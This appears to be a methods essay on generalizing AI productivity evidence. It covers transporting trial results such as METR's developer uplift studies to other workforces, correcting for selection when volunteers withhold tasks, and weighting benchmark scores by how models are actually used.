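All of these methods need a trial that is valid for its own participants. They also share the transport formula's main assumption, that people with the same recorded characteristics gain equally from AI, on average, in both populations. The data must therefore include every effect modifier that is more common in one population than in the other. Degtiar and Rose consider it usually worse to omit a modifier than to include an irrelevant variable, although irrelevant variables make extreme weights more likely.

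The overlap condition requires that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the study. It matters only for characteristics that change the effect, so a trial can do without left-handed programmers but needs newcomers. Degtiar and Rose describe an index, developed by Elizabeth Tipton, that measures the similarity between a study and its target from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, generalizing is very difficult, and above 0.9 the study closely resembles its target. For the trial with 20 newcomers, the index is √(0.2 × 0.7) + √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.86. Although this is fairly high, weighting still reduces the trial's effective sample size by 61%. If overlap fails, the company can narrow its question to veterans, rely on extrapolation, or look for another study.

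Finally, the treatment and the outcome must be the same in the study and the target population. Most transport methods assume this and adjust only for differences between the people. For AI this may be the hardest condition to meet, because reweighting the developers in a 2025 trial doesn't correct for their having used an older model.

Companies can partly check whether they have measured the right things. They can weight the trial's no-AI tasks to match their own workforce and compare the result with their own records of work without AI. If the trial predicts 2.55 hours and the records average four, the trial and the company differ in some way that wasn't measured. That difference may not affect the benefit of AI, though, and matching times wouldn't prove that the benefit is the same. The check is also getting harder as fewer engineers work without AI.

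### A simulated trial of AI-assisted code review

In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) tested the estimators on simulated data, where the true effect is known. They simulated 1,000 programmers and an experiment on whether generative AI helps reviewers find defects. Experienced programmers were less likely to take part, as in real life, which left about 175 participants. AI helped inexperienced reviewers most, and each extra year of experience reduced the benefit by less than the year before. The true average effect was 16.7 points on a scale of defect-detection performance. They ran the simulation 50 times with four estimators.

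| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in means between the two arms | Far too high |
| Linear regression with an interaction between AI and experience | Too high, but closer |
| Inverse probability of sampling weights | Centred near the true effect, but unstable |
| G-formula | Close to the true effect, and stable |

Frattini and colleagues attribute the regression's error to its fitting a straight line to a benefit that falls along a curve. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their description the g-formula also fits a straight line in each arm. Much of the difference between the two methods probably comes from the g-formula averaging its predictions over the target population's mix of experience. If the relationship had been more sharply curved, the g-formula could also have given a wrong estimate.

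*Assessing External Validity in Practice* (Galiani and Quistorff, 2022) also found in a simulation that weighting did worse when populations differed a lot. The simulation gave two countries the same underlying pattern of effects and made their populations less and less alike. Weighting increasingly showed a difference in effects where none existed, even when it used the true probabilities instead of estimated ones. Regression didn't, but its equation had the correct form. Both simulations also gave the estimators the one modifier that mattered, so they test how well the estimators adjust for a known modifier, not whether analysts can find the modifiers.

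### Modifiers that nobody measured

If a modifier is missing, its influence is fairly easy to express. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that when a hidden trait shifts the effect linearly,

bias = difference in effect across the trait × difference in its frequency

The second difference is the one that remains after adjusting for the measured characteristics. If either factor is zero, the trait does no harm.

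The forecast was an 18% speedup for a company where newcomers do 70% of the work. Suppose nobody recorded whether the code had good automated tests, which let an AI agent check its own changes. Suppose also that AI's effect is 40 percentage points better on well-tested code, for newcomers and veterans alike, and that such code accounts for 80% of the work in the study but 50% at the company. The bias is then 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12, so the forecast is 12 percentage points too high and the true speedup is 6%.

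In practice nobody knows either number, so analysts run a sensitivity analysis, which tries a range of values for each. If the company believes that no hidden trait changes the effect by more than 40 points or differs in frequency by more than 30 points, it would put the true effect between a 6% and a 30% speedup. To erase the speedup, the product of the two numbers would have to reach 18 points, for example 60 × 0.30 or 40 × 0.45.

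Comparison with a measured trait helps to judge whether a hidden trait could plausibly cancel the forecast. Familiarity changes the effect by 40 points, and its frequency differs by 50 points between the two populations, so adjusting for it moved the estimate by 20 points. To cancel the forecast, a hidden trait would need about nine tenths of that influence, over and above familiarity. That seems unlikely if familiarity is the programmer trait that matters most, but the comparison is less reassuring if nobody knows which trait does.

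Asiaee and colleagues offer a version without units, for traits that aren't simply present or absent. It uses two shares, each calculated after adjusting for the measured characteristics. One is the share of the variation in individual effects that the hidden trait explains, and the other is the share of the variation in study participation that it explains. The conclusion can change only if the product of the two shares reaches a threshold called the robustness value. In their example, the robustness value is 0.04 and the product for age, the strongest measured trait, is 0.02, so the hidden trait's product would have to be twice that of age. The calculation requires knowing how much effects vary between individuals, which no trial can observe directly, so the analyst must assume a value or try several. The resulting range can also be wrong if the limits used to calculate it are wrong. In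 their simulations, the range, before adding sampling error, never contained the true effect when the analyst understated the trait's influence on it.

The problem is easier if the trial measured the modifier and only the target's records lack it, because the analyst then has to guess only how common the modifier is in the target. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) applies the approach to a trial of help with quitting smoking among people in treatment for alcohol or drug use. With AI's effect on time taken at −30% for newcomers and +10% for veterans, the company saves time if newcomers do more than a quarter of the work, which a manager can probably judge without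 a survey.

### How transported estimates compare with real results

The best test of a transported estimate is a trial in the target population, but such tests are rare because anyone who has that trial usually doesn't need the estimate. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, searched the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that transported an effect, mostly in medicine. Only 20 addressed a practical question rather than developing a method. Eleven of the 20 had at least some outcome data from the target, and six compared the transported effect with the one observed there. Six comparisons are too few to estimate a success rate, and the better-documented tests are mostly discouraging.

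Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying contradictions*, tried to reconcile two trials of a drug against repeated preterm birth. The trials used nearly the same protocol. The first, with 463 women in the United States, found that the drug reduced the risk by about 18 percentage points. The second, with 1,708 women in nine countries, found no benefit. Women in the first trial had a much higher baseline risk, and 59% of them were Black, compared with 7% in the second.

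Transporting each trial's result to the other trial's population did not reproduce the other trial's finding, as it should have if the measured differences explained the conflict. The first trial's estimate, adjusted to the second population, was still a reduction of 18.6 points, and the second trial's estimate, adjusted to the first, was an increase of 5.2 points. Virkud and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator with flexible machine-learning models, so the mismatch probably isn't due to an overly simple regression. They suspect unmeasured effect modifiers, perhaps access to good care. But the interval for the first estimate ran from a reduction of 55.9 points to an increase of 8.8, which includes the second trial's result.

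Galiani and Quistorff used an experiment in which one organisation gave poor households in El Salvador, Uruguay and Mexico nearly identical housing upgrades. The effect on satisfaction was about three times as large in El Salvador as in the other countries. They weighted each pair of countries to resemble the third, and the effect carried over only to Uruguay. With Mexico as the target, even the households without upgrades still differed from those in the other two countries after weighting. A regression that let the effect depend on household characteristics found no significant evidence that the countries needed separate models. That is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, particularly since the final test used only half the data.

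Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) ran a larger test in *Beyond Reweighting*, using 680 psychology studies in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses, following the same procedures as closely as they could. Jin and colleagues adjusted each site's result for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology to predict the results at other sites. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the observed result less than 95% of the time. Sometimes the adjusted intervals did worse than unadjusted ones because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The paper also cites welfare-to-work experiments in which participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

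They also report that Kern and colleagues found adjusted estimates from another multi-site study to be right on average. But errors that average zero can still be large at individual sites, and a company deciding about its own engineers is affected only by the error at its own site.

Some reports of success concern the precision of the transported estimates, not their accuracy. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2024), another review, lists an analysis that transported results from two heart-failure trials to a patient registry with only a moderate loss of precision. But Manke-Reimers and colleagues note that the analysis lacked complete treatment and outcome data for the registry patients, so it couldn't check whether its estimates were accurate.

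These cases may make the methods look worse than they are. Virkud and colleagues chose their two trials because they conflicted, and researchers have less reason to investigate results that agree. The psychology studies weren't selected that way, and their sites shared a protocol, which should have made prediction easier. AI evaluators should probably adjust for known differences but report a wider range than the adjusted confidence interval.

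Jin and colleagues propose a way to set that range. In their data, the unexplained difference between two sites was usually no larger than the difference in measured characteristics, once both were put on a common scale. Intervals based on this pattern contained the observed results about as often as they should, and were much narrower than worst-case bounds. They limit the claim to studies that try to replicate one another and differ by accident. A company with a newer AI agent and different review rules is well outside that limit.

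### Use in studies of AI uplift

In early 2026, Frattini and colleagues knew of no study that had used transport methods in software engineering, the field that produced the trials of AI coding tools described so far. Medicine started using these methods earlier, but few medical studies apply them thoroughly. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation* found six applications among 458 records. Five of these used weighting, and only two discussed all the assumptions.

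Small trials would benefit least from weighting. If three of the 16 developers in METR's first study counted as newcomers, weighting the sample to match a company where 70% of developers are newcomers would leave an effective sample of about six people, however many tasks each completed. Frattini and colleagues advise researchers who already have plenty of students to recruit a few senior engineers instead of more students.

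Researchers can also make their results easier to transport without releasing participants' records. A company that wants to fit its own weights usually needs data on individuals, but to adjust for its mix of newcomers and veterans, it needs only each group's average hours with and without AI. Galiani and Quistorff show that a fitted regression is enough to adjust for more characteristics. Researchers would publish the regression's coefficients and their uncertainties, and the company would enter its own workforce's averages.

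## Volunteers who choose whether to take part and which tasks to submit

Weighting corrects a sample only for recorded traits. In METR's second developer trial, many people and tasks stayed out because of the benefit developers expected from AI, which personnel files don't record. This is selection on gains, where people or tasks enter or stay out of a study because of the benefit people expect from the treatment. A larger trial doesn't fix this, because the additional volunteers choose in the same way.

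### Entry into the study as part of the graph

To show selection on a causal graph, the analyst adds a node for whether a task is in the data, with arrows into it from everything that affects entry. The analyst sees only the tasks that entered. In a trial like METR's, one arrow comes from how well the task suits AI, since developers may hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI.

In a selection diagram, arrows run from S into the traits that differ between two populations. If only the share of newcomers differs, the analyst can still use the trial's estimate of the effect on newcomers. When volunteers choose which tasks to submit, the arrows run from a task's traits into S, because those traits determine whether the task enters the trial. The trial may then include hardly any of the tasks that matter most. A company that wants to transport METR's estimate to its own staff has both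 problems, because its staff differ from METR's developers and selection may already have made the estimate wrong for those developers.

Developers decide which tasks to withhold before the random assignment that determines whether they can use AI, so the two arms remain comparable. The trial therefore correctly estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0) | submitted], the average effect on the real work they submit. That may be far from the average effect over all their tasks.

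Selection after the coin flip biases the estimate more. Permission to use AI and the length of a task both affect whether the developer finishes it, so the two are correlated among finished tasks even though the coin flip made them independent across all tasks. Suppose each arm has ten one-hour tasks and ten ten-hour tasks, and AI doesn't change how long any of them takes. Developers finish everything in the AI arm but abandon five of the long tasks in the arm without AI. Finished tasks then average 5.5 hours with AI and 4 hours without, so AI appears to increase working time by 38%.

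### Why weighting by experience fails

Suppose AI cuts the time needed for half of a team's tasks by 50% and increases it by 10% for the other half. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the average effect is −20%. Suppose also that developers submit every task that AI slows down but only one in five of those it speeds up. Out of 100 tasks, the trial then includes 50 that AI slows down and 10 that it speeds up, so the estimated effect is (50 × 10 − 10 × 50) / 60 = 0. If junior and senior developers choose their tasks in the same way, the estimate is zero for both groups, and reweighting the groups cannot recover the −20%.

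Giving each suited task a weight of five would fix the estimate, but someone would have to record which tasks are suited, including those never submitted to the trial. Before developers choose what to submit, researchers could ask them to forecast how long each task on their to-do lists would take with and without AI. Weighting still fails if developers withhold all the suited tasks, because the trial then has no data on them.

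Recording volunteers' enthusiasm for AI doesn't solve the problem either. An enthusiast who agrees to do half of their work without AI probably has another reason to take part, such as needing the money or having work on which AI is little use. Because participation depends on both enthusiasm and these other reasons, the enthusiasts in the trial differ from those who refused. Giving them extra weight to make up for those who refused could leave the estimate as wrong as before.

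### The early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues found their 16 developers through professional networks and by writing to active contributors to popular open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs from their own project, splitting anything longer than two hours where possible. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI before a coin flip determined whether AI was allowed. When it was, they could use any AI tool or none. They also recorded their screens.

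The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw average times differ by 34%, more than the reported slowdown of 19%, because the regression adjusts for the AI-allowed tasks being, by chance, slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The recordings mostly support the self-reports. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by reported hours. Developers used AI on three of the 54 labelled tasks where it was forbidden.

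The developers had forecast that AI would cut their completion times by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut them by a similar amount. Outside experts were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the design to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI would change those times.

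Selection was probably a smaller problem in this trial than in the next one, but it was still present. During recruitment, nobody objected to working without AI, but one participant said afterwards that having to do so made them unlikely to join another such study. Participants described the tasks as ordinary but shorter than their usual work. The shorter tasks could bias the result either way, because small, well-defined jobs suit both AI and experts who know the code.

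Unfinished tasks don't explain the slowdown. Developers failed to complete seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks they had committed to, but those who completed all their tasks were still slowed by 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because they turned out to be too hard, and told the researchers that whether AI was allowed had not influenced the decision.

The trial's confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, accounts for chance differences between tasks but leaves out most of the uncertainty about other developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, an online reanalysis, attempts to include that uncertainty. It treats the trial's result as the sum of an average effect across possible studies, a deviation specific to this study, and sampling error. One trial isn't enough to estimate how large such deviations usually are, so the reanalysis takes their typical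 size from collections of medical and economic trials. The probability that AI slows developers down on average is then between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. With the widest of the priors taken from real trials, the average effect could be anywhere from a 55% cut in working time to a 193% increase.

That is a useful correction for anyone who treats the 19% as fixed. But drug trials are weak evidence of how much AI studies vary. The method also adds uncertainty in both directions, while selection on gains usually biases an estimate in one direction, and an analyst can often work out which.

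### The late-2025 trial

For its second trial, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Developers had since started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole job while the programmer does something else. The estimated change in task time was −18% for returning developers and −4% for new ones, and both intervals include zero.

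By then, more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI. One of the original participants said they were torn between helping with the research and wanting to use AI. METR gives no refusal rate. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, but it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand. That would be a 90% time saving, far outside the trial's average results.

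Unfinished no-AI tasks were another problem, and one developer finished none of theirs. Time also became harder to measure because developers could do unrelated work while an agent ran. They may report the whole period, which makes AI look slower than it is. Or they may report only the minutes spent prompting and checking, which leaves out the time lost switching between jobs. Some participants said the quality of the finished work, such as the number of tests, differed between the AI and no-AI conditions.

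METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more. Six of the 16 original developers are missing from the −18% figure, so the change from +19% to −18% is not quite a before-and-after comparison.

### Bounding the effect of withheld tasks

The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1990 that researchers with missing data should first work out what they can conclude without any assumption about why it is missing. The overall average is

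average = (1 − m) × observed effect + m × effect on the missing tasks

where m is the missing share, measured here in hours of work without AI. The analyst puts the lowest and highest possible values in the last term. AI can't cut a task's time by more than 100%. It has no natural upper limit, so suppose that it never more than doubles the time. With an observed effect of −4% and a fifth of the work missing, the average lies between 0.8 × (−4) − 20 = −23% and 0.8 × (−4) + 20 = +17%.

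This range contains the true average if the limits are right, but it is too wide to be much help. If we also assume that AI helps at least as much on the tasks developers withhold as on those they submit, the range narrows to between −23% and −4%.

To get a single number, the analyst has to guess the effect on the withheld work. If 20% is missing and AI would cut its time by 60%, the average is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−60), or about −15%. These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on both:

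| Share of work withheld | AI cuts its time by 30% | By 60% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7% | −10% | −13% |
| 20% | −9% | −15% | −21% |
| 40% | −14% | −26% | −38% |

We can't use METR's survey to choose a row in the table, because the 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of work they withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of all tasks would be missing. But the withheld tasks may be longer than the others. If they make up 20% of tasks and take three times as long without AI, they account for 43% of the hours, and if AI cut the time spent on them by 60%, the average change in time would be −28%. Asking each developer how many hours of work they withheld would have been more useful than the question METR asked.

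### Bounding the effect of unfinished tasks

David Lee (2009) developed a method for the other kind of missing data, where treatment changes who stays in the sample. He studied Job Corps, a US job-training programme that had randomized its applicants. Researchers wanted to measure its effect on wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the training might affect who finds a job. If it does, comparing wages between the two arms means comparing different kinds of workers.

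Lee's solution is to trim the arm with more complete data until both arms keep the same share of tasks. In the example where AI does nothing, developers finished all 20 AI tasks and 15 of the 20 no-AI tasks, so the analyst removes a quarter of the AI tasks. Removing the five longest leaves an average of 4 hours, the same as in the no-AI arm, which gives an effect of 0%. Removing the five shortest leaves an average of 7 hours, which gives an effect of +75%. The true effect is 0%, at the edge of the range, because the abandoned tasks were all long.

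The method requires random assignment and the assumption that AI never makes a developer less likely to finish a task. This assumption seems reasonable for most tasks. It would fail if an agent made such a mess of the code that a developer gave up on a task they would have finished by hand. The resulting range applies only to tasks that developers would finish with or without AI. If a task would never get done without AI, there is no time saved to measure, and the gain is the finished task.

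In the early-2025 trial, the unintended dropouts were split so evenly between the arms that Lee's method would trim only two or three of the 136 AI tasks. The late-2025 trial probably needs more trimming, but METR's account doesn't give the completion rate for each arm. The method can't correct for refusals or withheld tasks, because those were missing equally from both arms.

### Modelling who refuses

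Bounds make no attempt to say where in the range the truth lies. James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, does. Its classic application is to women's wages, which researchers observe only for women in paid work. One equation describes who enters the sample and another describes the outcome, and the model assumes that the unexplained parts of the two follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. If a share p of developers takes part, and those who gain most from AI are the most reluctant, then

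average saving among participants = μ − c × λ(p)

Here μ is the average saving among all developers, c measures how strongly reluctance to take part is associated with gains, and λ(p) is a known function of the bell curve that falls to zero as participation approaches 100%. A researcher can't estimate both μ and c from one participation rate. They also need something that changes who joins without changing how much AI helps them, and pay is a natural candidate.

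Suppose researchers offer randomly chosen developers either $50 or $150 an hour. At $50, 40% accept, and AI saves them 5% of their time. At $150, 80% accept, and it saves them 12%. The values of λ are 0.97 and 0.35, so c is (12 − 5) / (0.97 − 0.35) ≈ 11.4. The average saving among all developers, μ, would be 12 + 11.4 × 0.35, or about 16%.

The estimate for developers who join only at the higher rate is more reliable than the estimate for those who refuse every rate offered. If each developer accounts for the same amount of work and everyone who accepts $50 would accept $150, those who join only at the higher rate must save (0.8 × 12 − 0.4 × 5) / 0.4 = 19%. This calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. For the overall saving to reach 16%, the remaining 20% of developers, who refuse every rate, must save about 32%, and that figure depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Economists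 have criticized the model for this dependence for decades.

METR's pay cut can't substitute for randomized pay, because the tools also improved between the two trials, most of the participants changed, and developers' expectations rose. Randomizing pay in a future trial would be fairly cheap, and even a small difference in estimated time savings between the pay groups would show which way the refusals bias the result.

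### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

METR argues that its late-2025 estimate is likely a lower bound on the speedup for these developers, because the missing people and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. This assumes that expected gains correlate with actual ones, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. Developers in that trial expected AI to save them time but were slowed down, so they are poor judges of how much it helps them. They could still be right about which tasks benefit most, however, and the argument depends only on that ranking.

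An outside reanalysis of METR's published data allows a rough test of the ranking. It found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The ranking therefore looks somewhat informative. But the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large gap, and reported no uncertainty intervals, so the real difference may be smaller.

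Even if the ranking is right, the bias could be slight. If a fifth of the work is missing and AI would cut its time by 12%, as on the submitted tasks with high expectations, the estimate for new developers moves only from −4% to about −6%. A more generous assumption in the same reanalysis is that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, where the best developer had a 25% speedup. This gives an overall speedup of about 20%. The speedup could be much larger only if the missing tasks were unlike any the trial observed, as the developer's 20-hour jobs would be.

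People may also refuse to work without AI because they find it unpleasant, whether or not it is slower. One participant in METR's second trial compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which is both slower and less comfortable. In the first trial, 69% of developers kept using the code editor Cursor after the study, even though AI had slowed them down on average, and some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort. If comfort drives the refusals and is unrelated to time saved, AI would save as much time on the missing tasks as on the rest, on average, and their absence would cause no bias.

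One source of error counts against METR's claim. Developers who have worked with agents for months may have become slower without them. If so, the no-AI tasks take longer than they would have a year earlier, and the trial overstates how much faster AI has made these developers than they used to be. This is an error for a forecaster who wants to know how much AI has sped up software development since 2024, but not for a manager deciding whether to cancel the AI licences, because the staff really would be slower without AI.

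METR is probably right that its estimate understates the speedup. Withheld tasks, refusals to take part and abandoned long jobs all seem likely to hide some of the benefit, and the evidence for the opposite bias is weaker. But "lower bound" is too strong a term for an estimate of −4% whose interval runs to +9%. A forecaster could reasonably treat the estimate as a low guess and give more probability to a larger speedup than to a slowdown.

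### When organisations volunteer

Selection can also make gains look larger than they will be elsewhere. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) examines 111 randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households, of a programme in which the company Opower mailed households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the other 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. The utilities that joined early tended to serve more environmentally minded customers, who responded more to the letters, and utilities also began with their heaviest users. Each trial was large and properly randomized, and adjusting for household characteristics did not remove the error.

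The selection bias ran in a different direction from that in METR's trial. Opower's utilities got the programme by taking part, so those with most to gain joined first. METR's developers already had AI and had to give it up half the time if they took part, so those with most to gain from it stayed away. A company that volunteers to test a new coding agent is more like the utilities, so its result may overstate the benefit to companies that adopt later, even if the trial is flawless.

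Some researchers avoid relying on volunteers by using records of ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. It compares changes in output at firms that adopted AI tools early with changes at firms that adopted them late or not at all. After adopting coding agents, firms produced 23% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Nobody had to give up AI for the study, so developers had no reason to refuse to take part.

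The comparison requires that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts depends largely on how long it takes over security checks, legal approval and pilots, which plausibly has little to do with its growth. Even if that is right, firms that adopted may have expected more benefit than those that didn't, so the 23% describes adopters and may be too high for firms still waiting, just as the estimates from Allcott's first ten sites were too high for later ones. All 718 firms also chose to pay for a product that monitors their engineers, and they may be better than most at using new tools.

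### New designs

METR lists six ways to continue its research. Each reduces some kinds of selection, usually at a price:

| Design | What it reduces | What remains or gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks | Only people who can free up the time will join |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Refusals, because nobody gives up AI | Developers use AI where they expect it to help |
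| Questionnaires | Refusals and withheld tasks, since people can describe both | The gap between perceived and actual speedup |
| Fixed tasks set by the researchers | Withheld tasks | Refusals, and the tasks may be unlike real work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | All selection by human participants | Nobody measures what people gain |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Some withholding of tasks | More refusals, and less precise estimates |

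METR warns that the last design would make selection among developers worse. Each volunteer would face an even chance of doing all their work without AI, and the keenest AI users would be the first to decline. Volunteers who agreed and were then assigned to work without AI might also quit, which would be selection after randomization and would call for Lee's bounds.

METR has since tried a version of the fixed-task design in the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

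Participants in this pilot did not choose the task, and none of them had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. The speedup of 1.8 is therefore relative to an older model, Opus 4.6, and a forecaster can use it to estimate how much an upgrade would speed up this kind of task. To estimate uplift over working by hand, the forecaster would have to multiply it by the speedup from Opus 4.6 on the same task, and measuring that would again require volunteers who are willing to work without AI.

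## From benchmark tasks to the mix of tasks in real use

The 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot comes from work on a single script, so it is weak evidence about other research work. Benchmarks have the same problem, even with hundreds of tasks. They sample tasks the way trials sample people, so a score applies to someone's work only if the tested tasks resemble that work or an analyst can correct for the differences.

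### How tasks get into a benchmark

A researcher could sample a company's work by listing everything the staff did last month and picking tasks at random. Benchmark designers rarely do this. They need self-contained tasks, which a model can attempt without knowing what the team agreed in last week's meeting, and clear specifications, so that graders agree on what counts as success. Grading also has to be cheap, because they will repeat the test for every new model. Mathematics problems with numerical answers and programming exercises with automatic checks meet all these requirements, but deciding which experiment to run next does not.

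This selection biases the score because the traits that get a task into a benchmark also affect whether a model succeeds at it. Tasks that a computer can check are the easiest to train a model on and the easiest to put in a benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. Some selection lowers scores instead, because designers often want tasks that separate the newest models from older ones, and those tasks are harder than most everyday requests. For example, a score on competition mathematics probably understates how well a model helps with a household budget.

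Tests built from paid work can be selective too. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested three models on 322 jobs that clients had posted and freelancers had completed. *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, notes that Upwork kept only fixed-price jobs with one milestone and a clearly defined scope, leaving out open-ended and complex work. The results therefore apply to the jobs that are easiest to hand over.

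It helps to list the full population of tasks before choosing which ones to test. The research organisation Epoch AI has done this for AI research, dividing the work of a frontier company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Covering such a list is expensive, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, try to reduce the cost by having language models write the exams. That could fill many gaps in coverage. But exam questions are usually self-contained, so they won't test what a model does when much of the information it needs is known only to a colleague.

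### Weighting scores by use

If a benchmark reports a separate score for each domain, an analyst can weight the scores by how often the user meets each domain:

exposure-weighted score = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ

Here sₖ is the model's score in domain k and wₖ is that domain's share of use. Suppose a model gets 90% of coding tasks right and 50% of everything else. On a benchmark where 60% of the tasks are coding, it scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. At a company where coding is 20% of the tasks, the same model would get 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58% of tasks right.

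The mix of tasks can also change which model is best. A second model that gets 80% on coding and 60% elsewhere scores 72% on the benchmark, two points behind the first, but 64% at the company, six points ahead. It is the better choice for anyone whose work is less than half coding. Real models show similar patterns. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

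The analyst also has to decide whether to count requests or working hours. If coding makes up 20% of the company's requests but half of its working hours, the first model's score is 58% by requests and 70% by hours. The figure by requests shows how often someone gets a bad answer, and the figure by hours is closer to how much work AI could take over. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject economic size as a basis for choosing domains. They argue that anyone tracking frontier models should test them where they will have the most impact, so their benchmark includes chip design and law but not government or real estate. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but an estate agent would learn almost nothing from the results, however the domains were weighted.

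The same correction works on individual items. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) weights benchmark items the way analysts weight trial participants. With 60 coding items and 40 others, the weighted average is again 58%, and the effective sample size is 60 items.

### The inspection paradox

Domain scores are themselves averages, and an AI system may do excellently on one request and get a similar-looking one wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) places all tasks along a line. The AI system has correct answers at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is small near those points and largest in the middle of a gap.

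Gans compares the line to a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is an example of the inspection paradox, in which a point chosen at random is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. When the known points are scattered completely at random, the average gap that a user experiences is twice the ordinary average.

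The difference can reverse a decision. A user who can tolerate an average gap of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's average but should refuse it based on the walker's. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the walker's average to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans suggests this explains why models keep failing in surprising places while their average scores improve.

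The paradox applies when a benchmark gives every gap equal weight but users' tasks fall evenly along the line. A benchmark with one question per topic might come close to this, if the topics a model knows least about are also the broadest. The paradox doesn't apply to a benchmark that samples real requests at random, because its questions fall in long gaps as often as users' tasks do. The effect can also reverse. Developers have the most data about things people often ask, so common requests may lie mostly in short gaps. If 80% of a user's tasks fall on the 2-metre spans, the experienced average is 3.2 metres, which is better than the engineer's figure. The model is theoretical, so 6.8/5 is not a correction factor for a real benchmark's error rate.

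Users may also learn where the AI is unreliable. In Gans's model, a user who can see how reliable the AI is on each task hands over only the safe ones, and so gains from a tool that would be too risky to use blindly. Weights taken from usage records reflect this selection. If a company's engineers already avoid giving AI the tasks it does badly, weights from their chat logs give a fair estimate for current use but too high an estimate for all the company's work.

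### Estimating each category with fewer grades

Exposure weighting needs a reliable score in every category, and the hardest categories to grade tend to have the fewest grades. Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is a way to use a cheap signal, such as an AI judge's verdict, without trusting it. The judge marks every item, and a random subset also gets a trustworthy grade. Within each category,

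estimate = graded score − β × (judge's pass rate on graded items − judge's pass rate on all items)

Suppose experts grade 50 of 500 legal tasks and pass 60%. The judge passes 80% of those 50 but only 74% of all 500, which suggests that the graded tasks were slightly easier than the rest. With β = 0.5, the estimate falls to 60 − 0.5 × 6 = 57%. If the judge is equally lenient on all the tasks, its leniency raises both of its pass rates by the same amount and cancels out. The coefficient β, which is set from the data, affects how precise the estimate is.

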